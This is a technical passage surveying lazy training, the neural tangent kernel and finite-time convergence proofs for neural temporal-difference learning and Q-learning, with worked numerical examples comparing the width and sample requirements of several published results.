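Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, show that almost any smooth model, wide or not, trains like its linearisation if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large factor α. To reach a given target, the weights then have to move only a distance of order 1/α. The first-order change in the output is α times this distance, so it stays the same size as α grows. The second-order change is α times the distance squared, so it shrinks like 1/α.

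A model with one weight w shows the effect. Its output is αh(w), where h(w) = w + w², and it is trained from w = 0 to output 1. The linearised model is αw.

| α | Weight at which the model outputs 1 | Linearised output at that weight | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.62 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.0916 | 0.92 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The last column is a criterion that Chizat and colleagues derive for the squared error with target y*:

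κ = ‖h(w₀) − y*‖ × ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖²

Here w₀ is the initial weights, Dh is the first derivative of the model and D²h is the second. Dividing the distance to the target by the slope gives roughly how far the weights must move. Multiplying that by the curvature gives the change in slope along the way, and dividing by the slope again gives the relative change. If κ is much less than 1, the slope hardly changes before the model reaches its target. A small κ is sufficient but not necessary for this regime.

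The formula also shows why the output has to start near zero. Replacing h by αh divides κ by α, but it also changes the distance to the target to ‖αh(w₀) − y*‖. If h(w₀) is not zero, this distance grows in proportion to α and cancels the reduction in κ. Subtracting the initial output from the model avoids the problem.

For a fixed training time, Chizat and colleagues prove that the weights move by order 1/α and stay within order 1/α² of the path that the linearised model would follow, while the two models' outputs differ by order 1/α. The theorem requires a smooth model, so it doesn't strictly cover ReLU networks. For the squared error, they also give an explicit bound on the gap, and this bound grows with the square of the number of training steps. A projection like that of Cai and colleagues avoids such growth by capping how far the weights move.

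The factor 1/√m in the two-layer network is itself a case of output scaling. Consider a sum of m neurons multiplied by a factor c(m), where each neuron's contribution averages to zero at the start. Chizat and colleagues show that κ is then on average at most of order

1/√m + 1/(m c(m))

With c(m) = 1/√m, both terms vanish as the network gets wider. With c(m) = 1/m, the second term stays at 1 at any width. This is the mean-field scaling, in which individual neurons keep moving a substantial distance and training is best described as a change in the distribution of neurons. The convergence proofs therefore use a mean-field network with its output multiplied by √m, which grows with width.

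The survey *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment that keeps the width fixed and varies only the multiplier. A two-layer ReLU network with 200 neurons, whose output is multiplied by α/200, learns to imitate a target network with three neurons. With α = 30, the loss falls but the weights hardly move. With α = 0.1, the weights grow and cluster around the directions of the three target neurons.

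Agazzi and Lu (2019), in *Temporal-difference learning with nonlinear function approximation*, apply the same scaling to on-policy TD learning. Because TD does not descend an objective, they replace the descent argument of Chizat and colleagues with one based on the contraction of the Bellman operator, and again find that the weights move by order 1/α. Their result holds when the state space is finite, the tangent features can represent every function on it, and the initial output is close enough to zero.

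### What the linearisation is not

The semi-gradient update uses the gradient at the current weights. A first-order expansion there is accurate nearby, however far training has come. Unlike an expansion at the initial weights, though, its features change with every update, so the fixed-feature proofs don't apply from one update to the next. Maei, Szepesvári and colleagues (2009), in *Convergent Temporal-Difference Learning with Arbitrary Smooth Function Approximation*, built TD algorithms on this moving expansion and proved that they converge to locally optimal solutions. Cai and colleagues obtain the best function in a fixed class because the two expansions nearly coincide in their regime. In the one-weight model, the slope starts at 1 and ends training at 2.24 if α = 1, but at 1.02 if α = 100.

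A linearised network is linear in its weights but not necessarily in its inputs. Simon and colleagues contrast linearised networks with deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn. For example, the function w₂w₁x is linear in x, but doubling both weights quadruples it. Doubling W in the linearised ReLU network doubles its output, but as a function of x the output is made of linear pieces that meet at the boundaries where W_r(0)·x = 0. Training can change the slope of each piece but cannot move the boundaries.

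The tangent kernel also differs from the kernel that describes training only the last layer. In the two-layer network, training only the last layer would mean training the output signs b_r, with the neurons' outputs, max(0, W_r(0)·x)/√m, as features. The resulting kernel is also the covariance of the network's random initial output, which becomes a Gaussian process in the limit of infinite width, so researchers often name the kernel after that process. For an input paired with itself, this kernel equals 1/(2d), or 0.05 for d = 10, while the tangent kernel of the hidden weights equals 0.5. With this initialisation, the hidden layer accounts for most of what the full network would learn in the linearised regime, so keeping the signs fixed makes little difference.

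Both kernels correspond to random-feature models, which fix randomly drawn features and train only their coefficients. Training the last layer uses one random feature per neuron, and training the hidden layer uses d per neuron. Jacot and co-authors derived a recursion that links the two kernels in deeper networks. For ReLU networks, each new layer multiplies the previous tangent kernel by the share of neurons active on both inputs, then adds the last-layer kernel.

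The formula with the angle φ gives the kernel of an infinitely wide network. A finite network's kernel depends on the random draw of its weights. For two inputs 60 degrees apart, the infinite-width value is 0.167, and the measured value typically deviates from it by 0.024 at m = 100 and by 0.0024 at m = 10,000. The finite network's kernel also changes during training, as neurons switch on and off.

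Yang proves that, for essentially every standard architecture, including recurrent networks and transformers, the kernel at initialisation approaches a fixed limit as the width grows. Yang treats the claim that the kernel then stays constant during training as separate and leaves it to later work. This second claim does not follow from the first, because a mean-field network has the same initial kernel as the two-layer network here, up to a constant factor, yet its features can change completely.

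### The functions it can represent

If the weights can move at most a distance B, the linearised network can produce its initial function plus any combination of tangent features whose coefficient vector has length at most B. Cai and colleagues describe the infinite-width limit of this class as the initial function plus a ball of radius B in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space.

The space is built from the kernel. For a fixed input y, the function Θ(·,y) is the change that a correction at y causes at every other input. The space contains all weighted sums of such functions, together with the limits of these sums. It has its own measure of size, the norm. For the function f(x) = Σ_i a_i Θ(x,x_i), the squared norm is

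‖f‖² = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j Θ(x_i,x_j)

The norm of f is the shortest distance the weights must move to add f to the network's output. The ball of radius B is therefore the set of functions that can be added by moving the weights a distance of at most B.

The norm depends on a function's shape as well as its size. To add 1 to the output at one input and subtract 1 at another, the weights must move at least 2.4 if the inputs are 60 degrees apart, and at least 7.6 if they are 10 degrees apart. Cai and colleagues' bound on the squared gap grows with B³, so it is about 30 times as large in the second case.

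A function in the ball cannot exceed 0.71B at any input, so larger values require a larger B. With a reward of 1 at every step and γ = 0.99, the true value is 100, and raising an estimate from near zero to 100 requires B of at least 141. For uniform inputs in ten dimensions, the general bound then guarantees a typical gap of 10, or 10% of the value, only if the network has about 90 billion neurons. Dividing all rewards by 100 reduces this to about 9 million. This has the same effect as multiplying the network's output by 100, so it is Chizat and colleagues' scaling argument in another form. These neuron counts come from an upper bound, and real networks may need far fewer.

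Cai and colleagues call the class rich, but for this particular network it does not contain every function, even at infinite width. A neuron that is active on x is inactive on −x, so the linearised outputs at x and −x differ by

Q_lin(x;W) − Q_lin(−x;W) = (1/√m) Σ_r b_r W_r·x

which is linear in x. A function such as the product of three input coordinates violates this condition. The real two-layer network has the same limitation, because it has no constant terms inside its neurons. If one coordinate of x is a positive constant, no two inputs are opposite and the restriction has no effect.

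Agazzi and Lu note that models in this regime can express only functions in the corresponding kernel space. Some functions in that space have such large norms that learning them with fixed features is impractical, and networks with changing features have an advantage for these functions.

### The dispute over "lazy" training

Chizat and colleagues introduced the term "lazy training" for training runs in which the model and its linearisation follow nearly the same path throughout training. The term has since come to imply that such a network learns no features. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) disputes this implication.

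Researchers trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on part of text8, a text dataset, and measured how far the activations of the last hidden layer moved. The distance was 4.9 at a width of 10,000 and 10.6 at a width of 30,000, but the largest change in any single neuron was only 0.096 and 0.138, respectively. They also proved that the inner product of this layer's activations on two different inputs keeps changing during training, even when the layers are very wide. They concluded that the features of the layer as a whole evolve, although individual neurons barely move.

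Yang and Hu found in 2021 that word embeddings from the infinite-width kernel stay random and score close to zero on word analogies. St-Arnaud and colleagues also question this experiment, because its network had a single hidden layer and its inputs, one coordinate per word, were all orthogonal. With a second hidden layer and ReLU units, the activations for different words are correlated from the start.

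Much of the disagreement comes from how change is measured. In the two-layer network of the convergence proofs, the vector of hidden activations on a given input moves by at most B, whatever the width. Its initial length is about √(m/(2d)), which for d = 10 is 2.2 at m = 100 and 22 at m = 10,000. As the network gets wider, the change therefore vanishes relative to the initial length, though it need not vanish in absolute terms. The inner product that St-Arnaud and colleagues study is not divided by the width, so it can reflect a change that is negligible relative to the size of the layer. They also say that their analysis keeps the last hidden layer finite, whereas the usual limit takes all the hidden layers to infinity.

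The measurements also do not fully match the linearised regime. The theory predicts that the change in each neuron shrinks with width, but the largest change rose from 0.096 to 0.138.

Simon and colleagues keep the distinction between lazy and rich training, where "rich" means that the features change substantially. They say that every definition of feature learning requires at least that the hidden activations on a given input change from their initial values, and that these activations do not change in the infinite-width limit of the tangent kernel. The convergence proofs require only that the tangent features stay nearly fixed, which is a weaker condition than unchanged activations. St-Arnaud and colleagues accept that this weaker condition holds for wide networks, and their own proof uses the fixed limiting kernel.

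## Convergence of neural temporal-difference learning

A wide network is almost linear in its weights while they stay near their initial values, so the convergence proof for on-policy TD learning with fixed features almost applies to it. Cai and colleagues extended the proof to such networks by adding a projection step to the algorithm and bounding the error that the remaining nonlinearity can cause in each update. They gave the first explicit convergence rate for TD learning with a neural network, and most later proofs follow the same outline.

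### The algorithm and its limit

The algorithm trains the two-layer ReLU network by TD learning with two changes. If an update takes the weights outside the ball of radius B around W(0), the algorithm moves them to the nearest point of the ball. It also keeps a running average W̄ of the weight vectors and returns the network with weights W̄ at the end.

The proof assumes that each update uses a fresh transition from a state–action pair x to the next pair x′, drawn independently from the long-run distribution μ of the evaluated policy, so x and x′ have the same distribution. It also assumes that inputs have length 1, that no reward exceeds r̄ in absolute value, and that the inputs satisfy the density condition from the previous section, which ensures that few of them lie near the boundary where a neuron switches on or off.

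The natural limit for such an algorithm is the projected fixed point of the linearised network. The ball complicates its definition, because the functions that the weights can reach no longer form a linear space. Let g_lin(W) be the expected update of the linearised network at weights W. Cai and colleagues define W* as a point of the ball for which

g_lin(W*)·(W − W*) ≤ 0 for every W in the ball

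The expected update at W* does not point towards any other part of the ball. It is zero if W* lies in the interior, as with ordinary fixed features. If W* lies on the boundary, the update may point straight outwards, and the projection then cancels it. Projecting onto a convex set never increases distances, so the Bellman operator followed by the projection is still a γ-contraction, and the function Q_lin(·;W*) is unique even if the weights W* are not. Cai and colleagues call W* an approximate stationary point because it is stationary for the linearised network but only nearly so for the real one.

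This limit can be far from the true Q-function. In the previous section's example, where the true value is 100 everywhere, setting B = 1 puts W* on the boundary and gives estimates below 1 for nearly every draw of the initial weights. The algorithm still converges to those estimates at the theorem's rate.

### From linearisation error to a rate

The first step of the proof, given in the previous section, is that the squared gap between the network and its linearisation averages at most 4c₁B³/√m anywhere in the ball.

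The next step turns this into a bound on the updates. Let g(W) be the expected update of the real network. It differs from g_lin(W) because the TD error uses the real outputs at x and x′, and because some neurons have switched since initialisation, which changes the gradient. On-policy data matter here, since the bound on the gap at x also covers x′ only if the two have the same distribution. Averaged over initial weights, Cai and colleagues obtain

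‖g(W) − g_lin(W)‖² ≤ (56c₁B³ + 24c₂B + 6c₁B r̄²)/√m

where c₂ is another constant that depends on the inputs. The difference itself, without the square, therefore shrinks only like m^(−1/4), and this slow rate carries through to the final theorem.

One-point monotonicity then supplies the direction. Write D(W) for the mean-squared distance between Q_lin(·;W) and Q_lin(·;W*). The fixed-feature calculation, applied to the difference between the updates at W and at W*, gives at least (1−γ)D(W). The part left over, g_lin(W*)·(W* − W), cannot be negative, by the definition of W*. Hence

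(W* − W)·g_lin(W) ≥ (1−γ) D(W)

The linearised update always has a component towards W*, and the real update differs from it by a small amount. Since W and W* both lie in the ball, they are at most 2B apart, so this difference can push the weights away from W* by only a limited amount at each step. Expanding the squared distance after one update gives the descent lemma:

‖W(t+1) − W*‖² ≤ ‖W(t) − W*‖² − (2η(1−γ) − 8η²) D(W(t)) + error

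The term 8η² accounts for the length of the step, and the error is of order ηB‖g − g_lin‖. The projection cannot increase the distance to W*, because it maps the weights to the nearest point of a ball that contains W*.

With η = (1−γ)/8, the bracket equals (1−γ)²/8. Summing the inequality over T updates makes the distances cancel in pairs, and what remains is the initial squared distance, which is at most B². The average of D over training is therefore at most 8B²/((1−γ)²T), plus the linearisation error. The sum controls only this average, and a single late update could be worse. That is why the algorithm returns averaged weights: Q_lin is linear in W and squaring is convex, so the error at W̄ is at most the average of the errors. Going back from Q_lin to the real network doubles the bound and adds another linearisation error:

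E[(Q(x;W̄) − Q_lin(x;W*))²] ≤ 16B²/((1−γ)²T) + O(B³m^(−1/2) + B^(5/2)m^(−1/4))

Here O(·) hides factors that do not depend on m, T or B.

This theorem covers expected updates. A sampled update adds noise, which raises the squared distance to W* by at most η²σ² per step on average, where σ² bounds the variance of the sampled semi-gradient. A step size of order 1/√T keeps the total noise below σ², but it also slows progress, and the first term becomes

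16(B² + σ²)/((1−γ)²√T)

with the same width terms as before.

Both bounds measure the distance to Q_lin(·;W*). For the distance to the true Q-function, Cai and colleagues double the first term and add

2 E[(ΠQ^π(x) − Q^π(x))²]/(1−γ)²

where Π projects onto the functions that the linearised network can reach within the ball. With a linear class, the Pythagorean theorem gave the milder factor 1/√(1−γ²) for the unsquared error. With a ball, the error of the projection need not be orthogonal to the class, so the proof falls back on adding lengths. At γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies the squared approximation error by 20,000. The term vanishes in the limit of infinite width if Q^π lies in the limiting class.

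### What the numbers say

With γ = 0.99 and B = 1, and ignoring the width terms, the bound for expected updates falls to a mean-squared error of 0.1 (a typical error of 0.32) after 1.6 million updates. With B² + σ² = 2, the bound for sampled updates falls to the same level after about 10^13 updates.

With B = 1, an untrained wide network has a mean-squared distance of at most 0.5 from the limit, because W* is at most 1 away from the initial weights and moving that far changes the output by at most 0.71. The bound for expected updates therefore falls below this untrained bound only after 320,000 updates, and the bound for sampled updates only after 4 × 10^11.

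The proof itself supports a much smaller figure. Cai and colleagues state one formula that holds for every T, and the short runs make it loose. Once T exceeds (8/(1−γ))², or 640,000 at γ = 0.99, an intermediate step of their proof gives

2(B² + σ²)/((1−γ)√T)

This reaches 0.1 after 16 million samples, but B² + σ² = 2 is optimistic. The proof's estimate of σ² is 12B² + 12 + 3r̄², which is at least 24 at B = 1 and raises the count to at least 2.5 billion samples.

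The width requirement is harsher. If the hidden constant is 1, the term B^(5/2)m^(−1/4) falls to 0.1 at m = 10^4 for B = 1, but only at m = 10^14 for B = 10. Part of this increase is due to scale, because a network with B = 10 can represent values ten times as large, which makes a squared error of 0.1 a much stricter target. Allowing a proportionate squared error of 10 reduces the required width to 10^6.

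The hidden constant is larger than 1, however. The proof for expected updates multiplies the semi-gradient error by 4B/(1−γ), which is 400 here. For uniform inputs in ten dimensions, this error itself has a constant of about 12. Since the width grows with the fourth power of the product of these two factors, even B = 1 requires more than 10^18 neurons.

These are sufficient conditions, and the proof assumes the worst case at every step. It takes the linearisation error to push directly away from W* every time, and training to move the neurons most likely to switch. An actual problem need not have all of these properties at once. A required width of 10^18 is therefore not evidence that TD learning will fail with a few hundred neurons, though the theorem gives no reason to expect success at that size either. With B fixed, the theorem does establish that the error relative to Q_lin(·;W*) goes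 to zero as the width and the number of updates grow, so divergence like that of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's spiral cannot occur in this limit.

### Capping every neuron, or none

Cayci, Satpathi and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Complexity and Overparameterization Bounds for Temporal Difference Learning*, object that Cai and colleagues give no explicit bound on the approximation error, which might persist however large the width and the radius. Cayci and colleagues instead assume that an infinitely wide linearised network can represent the true value function with no neuron moving further than ν/√m, for some constant ν.

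Two changes to the network make this assumption less restrictive. The first adds a constant coordinate to each input. This removes the limitation on opposite inputs described in the previous section, and functions in the kernel's space can then approximate any continuous function on a compact set arbitrarily well. The second initialises the neurons in pairs with equal weights and opposite output signs, so the network's output starts at exactly zero.

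One of their two algorithms limits each neuron separately instead of using a single ball. After every update, it projects each W_r back to within R/√m of its starting point, where R is at least slightly larger than ν. This enforces the even spread of movement assumed in the previous section's rough estimate, where the squared gap falls like 1/m rather than 1/√m. It also makes the density condition unnecessary, because the limit applies to every neuron whatever its initial weights, so the randomness of those weights is enough to ensure that few neurons lie near their switching boundary.

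The second gain comes from the assumption about the true value function. In the proof of Cai and colleagues, the nonlinearity can contribute the same error at every step, however accurate the estimates are. Cayci and colleagues compare the estimates with the true value function, which the Bellman operator leaves unchanged, so the average TD error at a state shrinks as the estimates improve. The nonlinear terms are multiplied by the TD error, so they shrink too.

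Together these changes cut the required width from order 1/ε⁴ to order 1/ε, where ε is the mean-squared error. With ten-dimensional inputs, γ = 0.99 and both ν and R close to 1, the explicit condition still requires about 3 × 10^11 neurons for a typical error of 0.3, compared with more than 10^18 above.

The other algorithm uses early stopping instead of projection. The proof considers the first time any neuron has moved further than λ/√m from its starting point, for a suitable constant λ. The descent argument holds until then. It bounds the accumulated value error, and the average part of a neuron's movement is proportional to that error. A concentration inequality bounds the random part. So, with high probability, no neuron moves further than this distance before training stops.

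Training without a strict limit is much closer to how people train networks, but the proof then needs very small steps, and both the width and the number of samples grow like 1/ε³. The allowed distance λ is inversely proportional to 1−γ and to the tolerated failure probability. With a failure parameter of 0.1 and the settings above, λ is 30,000 and the required width is around 10^25. The guarantee does not cover training past the chosen stopping time.

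For linear features, *A Robust $\widetilde{\mathcal{O}}(1/\sqrt{T})$ Rate for Unprojected TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves a rate of 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, for TD learning without projection. Proofs for neural networks still tend to use projection. *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (2026) bounds the error of a neural critic when the agent sees only part of the state, provided the projection radius is large enough.

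### Correlated samples

A real agent learns from a trajectory, so the current weights depend on the states it has just visited. The sampled update is then a biased estimate of the expected update, which adds a bias term to the descent lemma. Bhandari and colleagues showed how to bound this bias for fixed features, and the same argument works here. The state distribution of a mixing chain quickly approaches its long-run distribution. If the distance between them falls by 10% per step, for example, less than 0.1% of it is left after 66 steps. The weights barely move in so few steps, because the projection limits the size of every update. The current state is therefore nearly independent of the weights from a few dozen steps earlier, which are close to the current weights.

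Cai and colleagues already include this extension in an appendix, for deeper ReLU networks. With high probability over the initial weights, the squared error is at most of order

(B²H⁵/√T + B^(8/3)H⁸/m^(1/6)) × log³m × log T

where H is the number of trained layers. This version also drops the density condition, at the cost of a slower rate in the width. Its dependence on depth is extreme. Going from one layer to three multiplies the width term by 3⁸ = 6,561, and offsetting that takes a network about 10^23 times as wide.

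Xu and Gu obtained a similar result for Q-learning with deep ReLU networks in 2020. According to *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (2026), the squared error in their result falls like 1/√T + m^(−1/6) up to logarithms, plus a projection error, and the proof assumes conditions on the chain's mixing and on the features under the data-gathering policy. Independent sampling has thus been the easiest assumption to remove, and removing it adds a logarithmic factor and a dependence on the mixing time.

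### Deeper networks and a sharper norm

Tian, Paschalidis and Olshevsky (2023), in *On the Performance of Temporal Difference Learning With Neural Networks*, prove a bound for any number of hidden layers and a ball of fixed radius, and improve the width term to 1/√m up to logarithms. They assume nothing about the density of the inputs or the form of the value function, and they allow correlated samples. The state space must be finite and the activation function smooth, which excludes ReLU but admits similar functions such as GeLU and ELU. For smooth activations, the second derivative of the network with respect to its weights shrinks like 1/√m, so the gradient changes by at most that order over a ball of fixed radius.

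Their main tool is a more careful form of one-point monotonicity. Let ξ be the gap between two value estimates at the current state and ξ′ the gap at the next state. On-policy, the two have the same distribution, so E[(ξ′ − ξ)²] = 2E[ξ²] − 2E[ξξ′], and therefore

E[ξ²] − γE[ξξ′] = (1−γ) E[ξ²] + (γ/2) E[(ξ′ − ξ)²]

The standard argument discards the second term on the right, which can be much larger than the first. Suppose two states alternate and the gap is +1 at one and −1 at the other. At γ = 0.99 the first term is 0.01 and the second is 1.98, so the pull towards the solution is 199 times as strong as the standard bound implies. If the gap is the same at every state, the second term is zero and the standard bound is exact. TD learning therefore corrects errors that differ between successive states faster than an error common to all states.

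Tian and colleagues measure the error by the whole right-hand side. They compare the trained network with the best actual network in the ball, whereas Cai and colleagues used the best linearised one. They stress that they do not linearise the network around its initial weights, but their proof requires the gradient to change little across the ball, so the network has to be nearly linear there.

The comparison with the best network is weak because, if that network is accurate to within e at every state, the theorem bounds a squared error by a term of order e rather than e². If e = 0.01 and the hidden constant is 1, the bound on the combined measure is 0.01. Dividing by 1−γ to bound the ordinary mean-squared error gives 1 at γ = 0.99, even though the best network is accurate to within 0.01.

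Tian and colleagues also criticise earlier proofs, naming those by Xu and Gu and by Cayci and colleagues, for using a radius that shrinks like 1/√m, which they say keeps the network close to its initial condition. This is misleading for the proof by Cayci and colleagues, because the limit R/√m applies to each neuron separately, so the m neurons together can move a distance R at any width. A radius also means little without the scale of the weights. Dividing every hidden weight of a two-layer ReLU network by √m and multiplying the network's output by √m leaves the function unchanged, but turns a ball of radius B into one of radius B/√m.

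Using their own parametrisation, Tian and colleagues trained value networks for fixed policies on three standard control tasks, Mountain Car, CartPole and Acrobot. Networks with a constant radius reached a substantially lower Bellman error than networks whose radius shrank like 1/√m, and the gradients moved measurably away from their initial values. However, the runs lasted only 2,000 or 5,000 steps, and a low Bellman error does not guarantee accurate values. They expect their theory to be most useful at moderate widths of around 100, where the network is linear enough to converge but can still improve on random features.

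In *An Improved Finite-time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, Ke, Wen and Zhang (2024) reduce the number of samples needed for a mean-squared error of ε from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε, up to logarithms. They again use smooth activations, a projection and correlated samples.

For fixed features, the corresponding rate depended on the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ. This eigenvalue is zero when a network has more weights than states, so that argument gives no convergence rate. Ke and colleagues avoided the problem with an analysis based on subspaces, which they expect will also remove the eigenvalue condition from analyses of linear Q-learning and linear actor–critic methods.

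The table gives the orders of growth for a mean-squared error ε. Cayci and colleagues state theirs for the unsquared error, so those are converted here.

| Result | Network | Control on the weights | Width | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | ReLU, one hidden layer | ball | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε² |
| Xu and Gu | ReLU, any depth | ball | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε² |
| Cayci and colleagues | ReLU, one hidden layer | early stopping | 1/ε³ | 1/ε³ |
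| Cayci and colleagues | ReLU, one hidden layer | limit per neuron | 1/ε | 1/ε² |
| Tian and colleagues | smooth, any depth | ball | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Ke and colleagues | smooth, any depth | ball | 1/ε² | 1/ε |

The rows are not fully comparable because they treat the approximation error differently and hide different constants, which depend on the depth, the radius and γ. Xu and Gu's row is for Q-learning, which needs stronger assumptions about the data.

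Faster rates have since appeared for other versions of the algorithm. *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* analyses a version of neural TD that updates its target network after every gradient step. The initial error decays exponentially with training, up to a shift that is the same for all actions, but errors from sampling and finite width remain.

### Scaling the output instead of widening the network

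Agazzi and Lu need neither the projection nor a large width, because a large output multiplier α keeps the weights near their initial values. They study the expected updates in the limit of small steps, where training follows a differential equation, and prove exponential convergence.

Their first theorem covers a finite state space on which the tangent features can represent every function. It states that

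‖V^π − αV(w(t))‖² ≤ ‖V^π − αV(w(0))‖² × exp(−(1−γ)t/(2κ²))

The norm weights functions by the inverse of the tangent kernel, and κ measures how far this norm can differ from the usual average over states. If the network learns some functions much more slowly than others under this kernel, κ is large and the guaranteed convergence rate is slow.

The proof needs no projection. As long as the weights are within a small ball, the kernel barely changes and the error decays exponentially. Because of this decay, the weights move a total distance of only order 1/α, so for large enough α they never reach the edge of the ball.

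The theorem requires α to exceed the size of the value function by a problem-dependent factor that includes 192/(1−γ)². At γ = 0.99 this factor is 1.9 million, even if every other constant equals 1. The assumption about the features also means that the network must have at least as many parameters as there are states. Agazzi and Lu concede that this is unrealistic for applications such as Go, and Cayci and colleagues add that a table would need fewer parameters.

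When there are more states than parameters, Agazzi and Lu prove a weaker result. If the initial output is zero and α is large enough, training converges exponentially to a fixed point that attracts nearby weights. Its error is at most (1−λγ)/(1−γ) times the smallest error that the tangent features allow, plus a term of order 1/α. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy found the same factor for TD(λ) with fixed features.

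Agazzi and Lu tested this theorem on Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's counterexample, in which a one-parameter model traces a spiral and TD learning follows it outwards. They shifted the problem so that the model starts at zero and the true value function lies at the centre of the spiral. The estimates still diverged with α = 1 but converged with α = 100. Scaling up the spiral makes the part near the starting point almost straight, so TD learning behaves there as it would with a single fixed feature.

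In this case, the scaling removes the divergence but does not make the value estimate more accurate. With the parameters that Agazzi and Lu print, the tangent line at the starting point runs mostly sideways rather than towards the centre. For very large α, the fixed point on this line lies at distance 12.7 from the true value function, compared with 12.6 for the starting point.

Neural networks gave better results when they had enough neurons. A network with 100 ReLU neurons and α = 500 converged exponentially to the exact values of a 30-state chain for discount factors between 0.8 and 0.9. A network with 10 neurons and α = 100 settled at a local fixed point on a 50-state chain.

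### Nearly reversible environments

Brandfonbrener and Bruna, working at the same time, took a route that restricts the environment instead of the network. As the introduction to semi-gradients noted, the average TD update with fixed features is an exact gradient when the chain of states is reversible. Ollivier proved in 2018, as Tian and colleagues recount, that this holds for nonlinear networks too. In that case TD learning is gradient descent on the combined error

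(1−γ) E[ξ²] + (γ/2) E[(ξ′ − ξ)²]

where ξ is now the gap between the estimate and the true value. The argument needs no linearisation and no large width. The error, however, is in general a nonconvex function of the weights, so descent may stop at a poor stationary point.

If the chain is not reversible, the average update is the sum of this gradient step and a remainder, which produces the rotation in the spiral example. The combined error still falls as long as the gradient part is longer than the remainder. When the network has enough parameters for its gradients to span every function on the states, the gradient part vanishes only at the true value function, so if the chain is close enough to reversible, the error keeps falling until the estimates reach that function. With fewer parameters, the gradient part can vanish while the estimates are still wrong. This matches Agazzi and Lu's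 account of Brandfonbrener and Bruna's results, in which TD learning in a sufficiently reversible environment converges when the network has enough parameters and does not diverge when it has fewer.

Near-reversibility is a strong condition on the environment and the policy. Tian and colleagues say that policies in practice are almost never reversible. For example, a game in which the player advances through levels and never returns violates the condition on every transition between levels.

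## Q-learning and off-policy data

The convergence proof for neural TD learning requires the next state–action pair to have the same distribution as the current one. Q-learning breaks this requirement because the data come from a different policy than the one being learned, and the target uses the next action with the highest estimated value, which the data-gathering policy may rarely take. Sutton and Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the "deadly triad" because it can make the estimates diverge. Yet *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) points out that many deep reinforcement learning algorithms combine all three successfully.

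Linearisation gives convergence theorems for Q-learning only under a strong assumption about the data. It is more useful for working out when and why training diverges.

### The assumption in the convergence theorem

Let ξ be the gap between two value estimates at the current state–action pair, and ξ′ the gap at the next pair. The on-policy proof relies on E[ξ′²] = E[ξ²]. In Q-learning, ξ′ is the difference between two maxima, so it can be as large as the largest gap at any action, even if that action is rare in the data. E[ξ′²] can then be several times E[ξ²], and the proof fails. A wider network doesn't help, because the problem already occurs in linear Q-learning.

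Cai and colleagues assume the difficulty away. Their neural Q-learning algorithm is their neural TD algorithm with a maximum in the target, trained on independent transitions from a fixed exploration policy. They require a constant ν > 0 such that, for all weights W₁ and W₂ in the ball,

E[(Q_lin(s,a;W₁) − Q_lin(s,a;W₂))²] ≥ (γ+ν)² E[(max Q_lin(s,·;W₁) − max Q_lin(s,·;W₂))²]

Here s and a follow the exploration policy's long-run distribution, and each maximum is over actions. The left side is the average of ξ², and the right side contains the average of ξ′², because the next state has the same distribution as the current one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E[ξ²] − γE[ξξ′] is at least ν/(γ+ν) times E[ξ²]. This factor replaces the 1−γ of on-policy learning, and the rest of the proof still holds. The squared distance to the projected fixed point therefore falls at the same rate in T and m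 as for neural TD learning.

For example, suppose there are four actions and the exploration policy picks each with probability 1/4. Take two value functions that agree everywhere except at the greedy action of each state, where they differ by Δ. The condition's left side is Δ²/4, because only a quarter of the data involve the greedy action. The right side is (γ+ν)²Δ², because the maxima differ by Δ in every state. The condition therefore requires γ+ν ≤ 1/2, so γ must be below 0.5, whereas practitioners typically use values around 0.99.

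The limit on γ is highest under uniform exploration. If the policy takes some actions less often than others, one can choose the two functions so that the greedy action is the rarest one, and the limit falls to the square root of that action's probability. With 18 actions, as on an Atari controller, γ can be at most 0.24 even under uniform exploration. The condition covers only functions that the linearised network can represent within the ball, so a small class may contain no such pair, but a class rich enough to value the actions separately does contain one. A richer class helps with approximation error but makes this condition harder to meet.

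The condition is sometimes close to the actual threshold for divergence. In the earlier one-state example, where two equally frequent actions have features 1 and 2, it requires γ below 0.79, and linear Q-learning diverges above 0.83. Cai and colleagues concede that the assumption is strong but knew of no weaker one, even for linear Q-learning. The condition of Melo and colleagues implies this assumption. Most of the newer linear results that Wang surveys are for modified algorithms, for example with target networks, truncation or regularisation.

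### Deep networks and correlated samples

Xu and Gu (2019), in *A Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Learning with Neural Network Function Approximation*, removed two other restrictions by allowing any number of ReLU layers and using data from one trajectory of a fixed policy. They assume the trajectory's state distribution approaches its long-run distribution at a geometric rate.

They keep a condition on the data, which applies to the tangent features directly. For some α > 1, every direction v in weight space and all weights W in the ball, it requires

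E[(∇Q(s,a)·v)²] > αγ² E[(∇Q(s,a_W)·v)²]

where the gradients are those at the initial weights and a_W is the greedy action under W. This is the condition of Melo and colleagues with the constant 2(1+ε) lowered to α. The four-action test gives the same limit of 0.5 on γ. Taken literally, the strict inequality also fails whenever a finite problem has fewer state–action pairs than the network has weights, because some directions v then leave every estimate unchanged and both sides are zero. Xu and Gu note that their analysis also works with the slightly weaker condition of Cai and colleagues, which avoids this defect.

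Their proof splits the expected progress of an update into three parts: the linearisation error, the bias from correlated samples, and a part that always points towards the solution. With high probability over the initial weights, the squared distance to the optimal Q-function Q*, averaged over all T iterates, is at most

3E[(ΠQ* − Q*)²]/(1−γ)² + O(1/√T + m^(−1/6))

up to logarithmic factors. The constants also contain 1/β and 1/β², where β = 1 − 1/√α, so the bound becomes useless as the data condition approaches failure.

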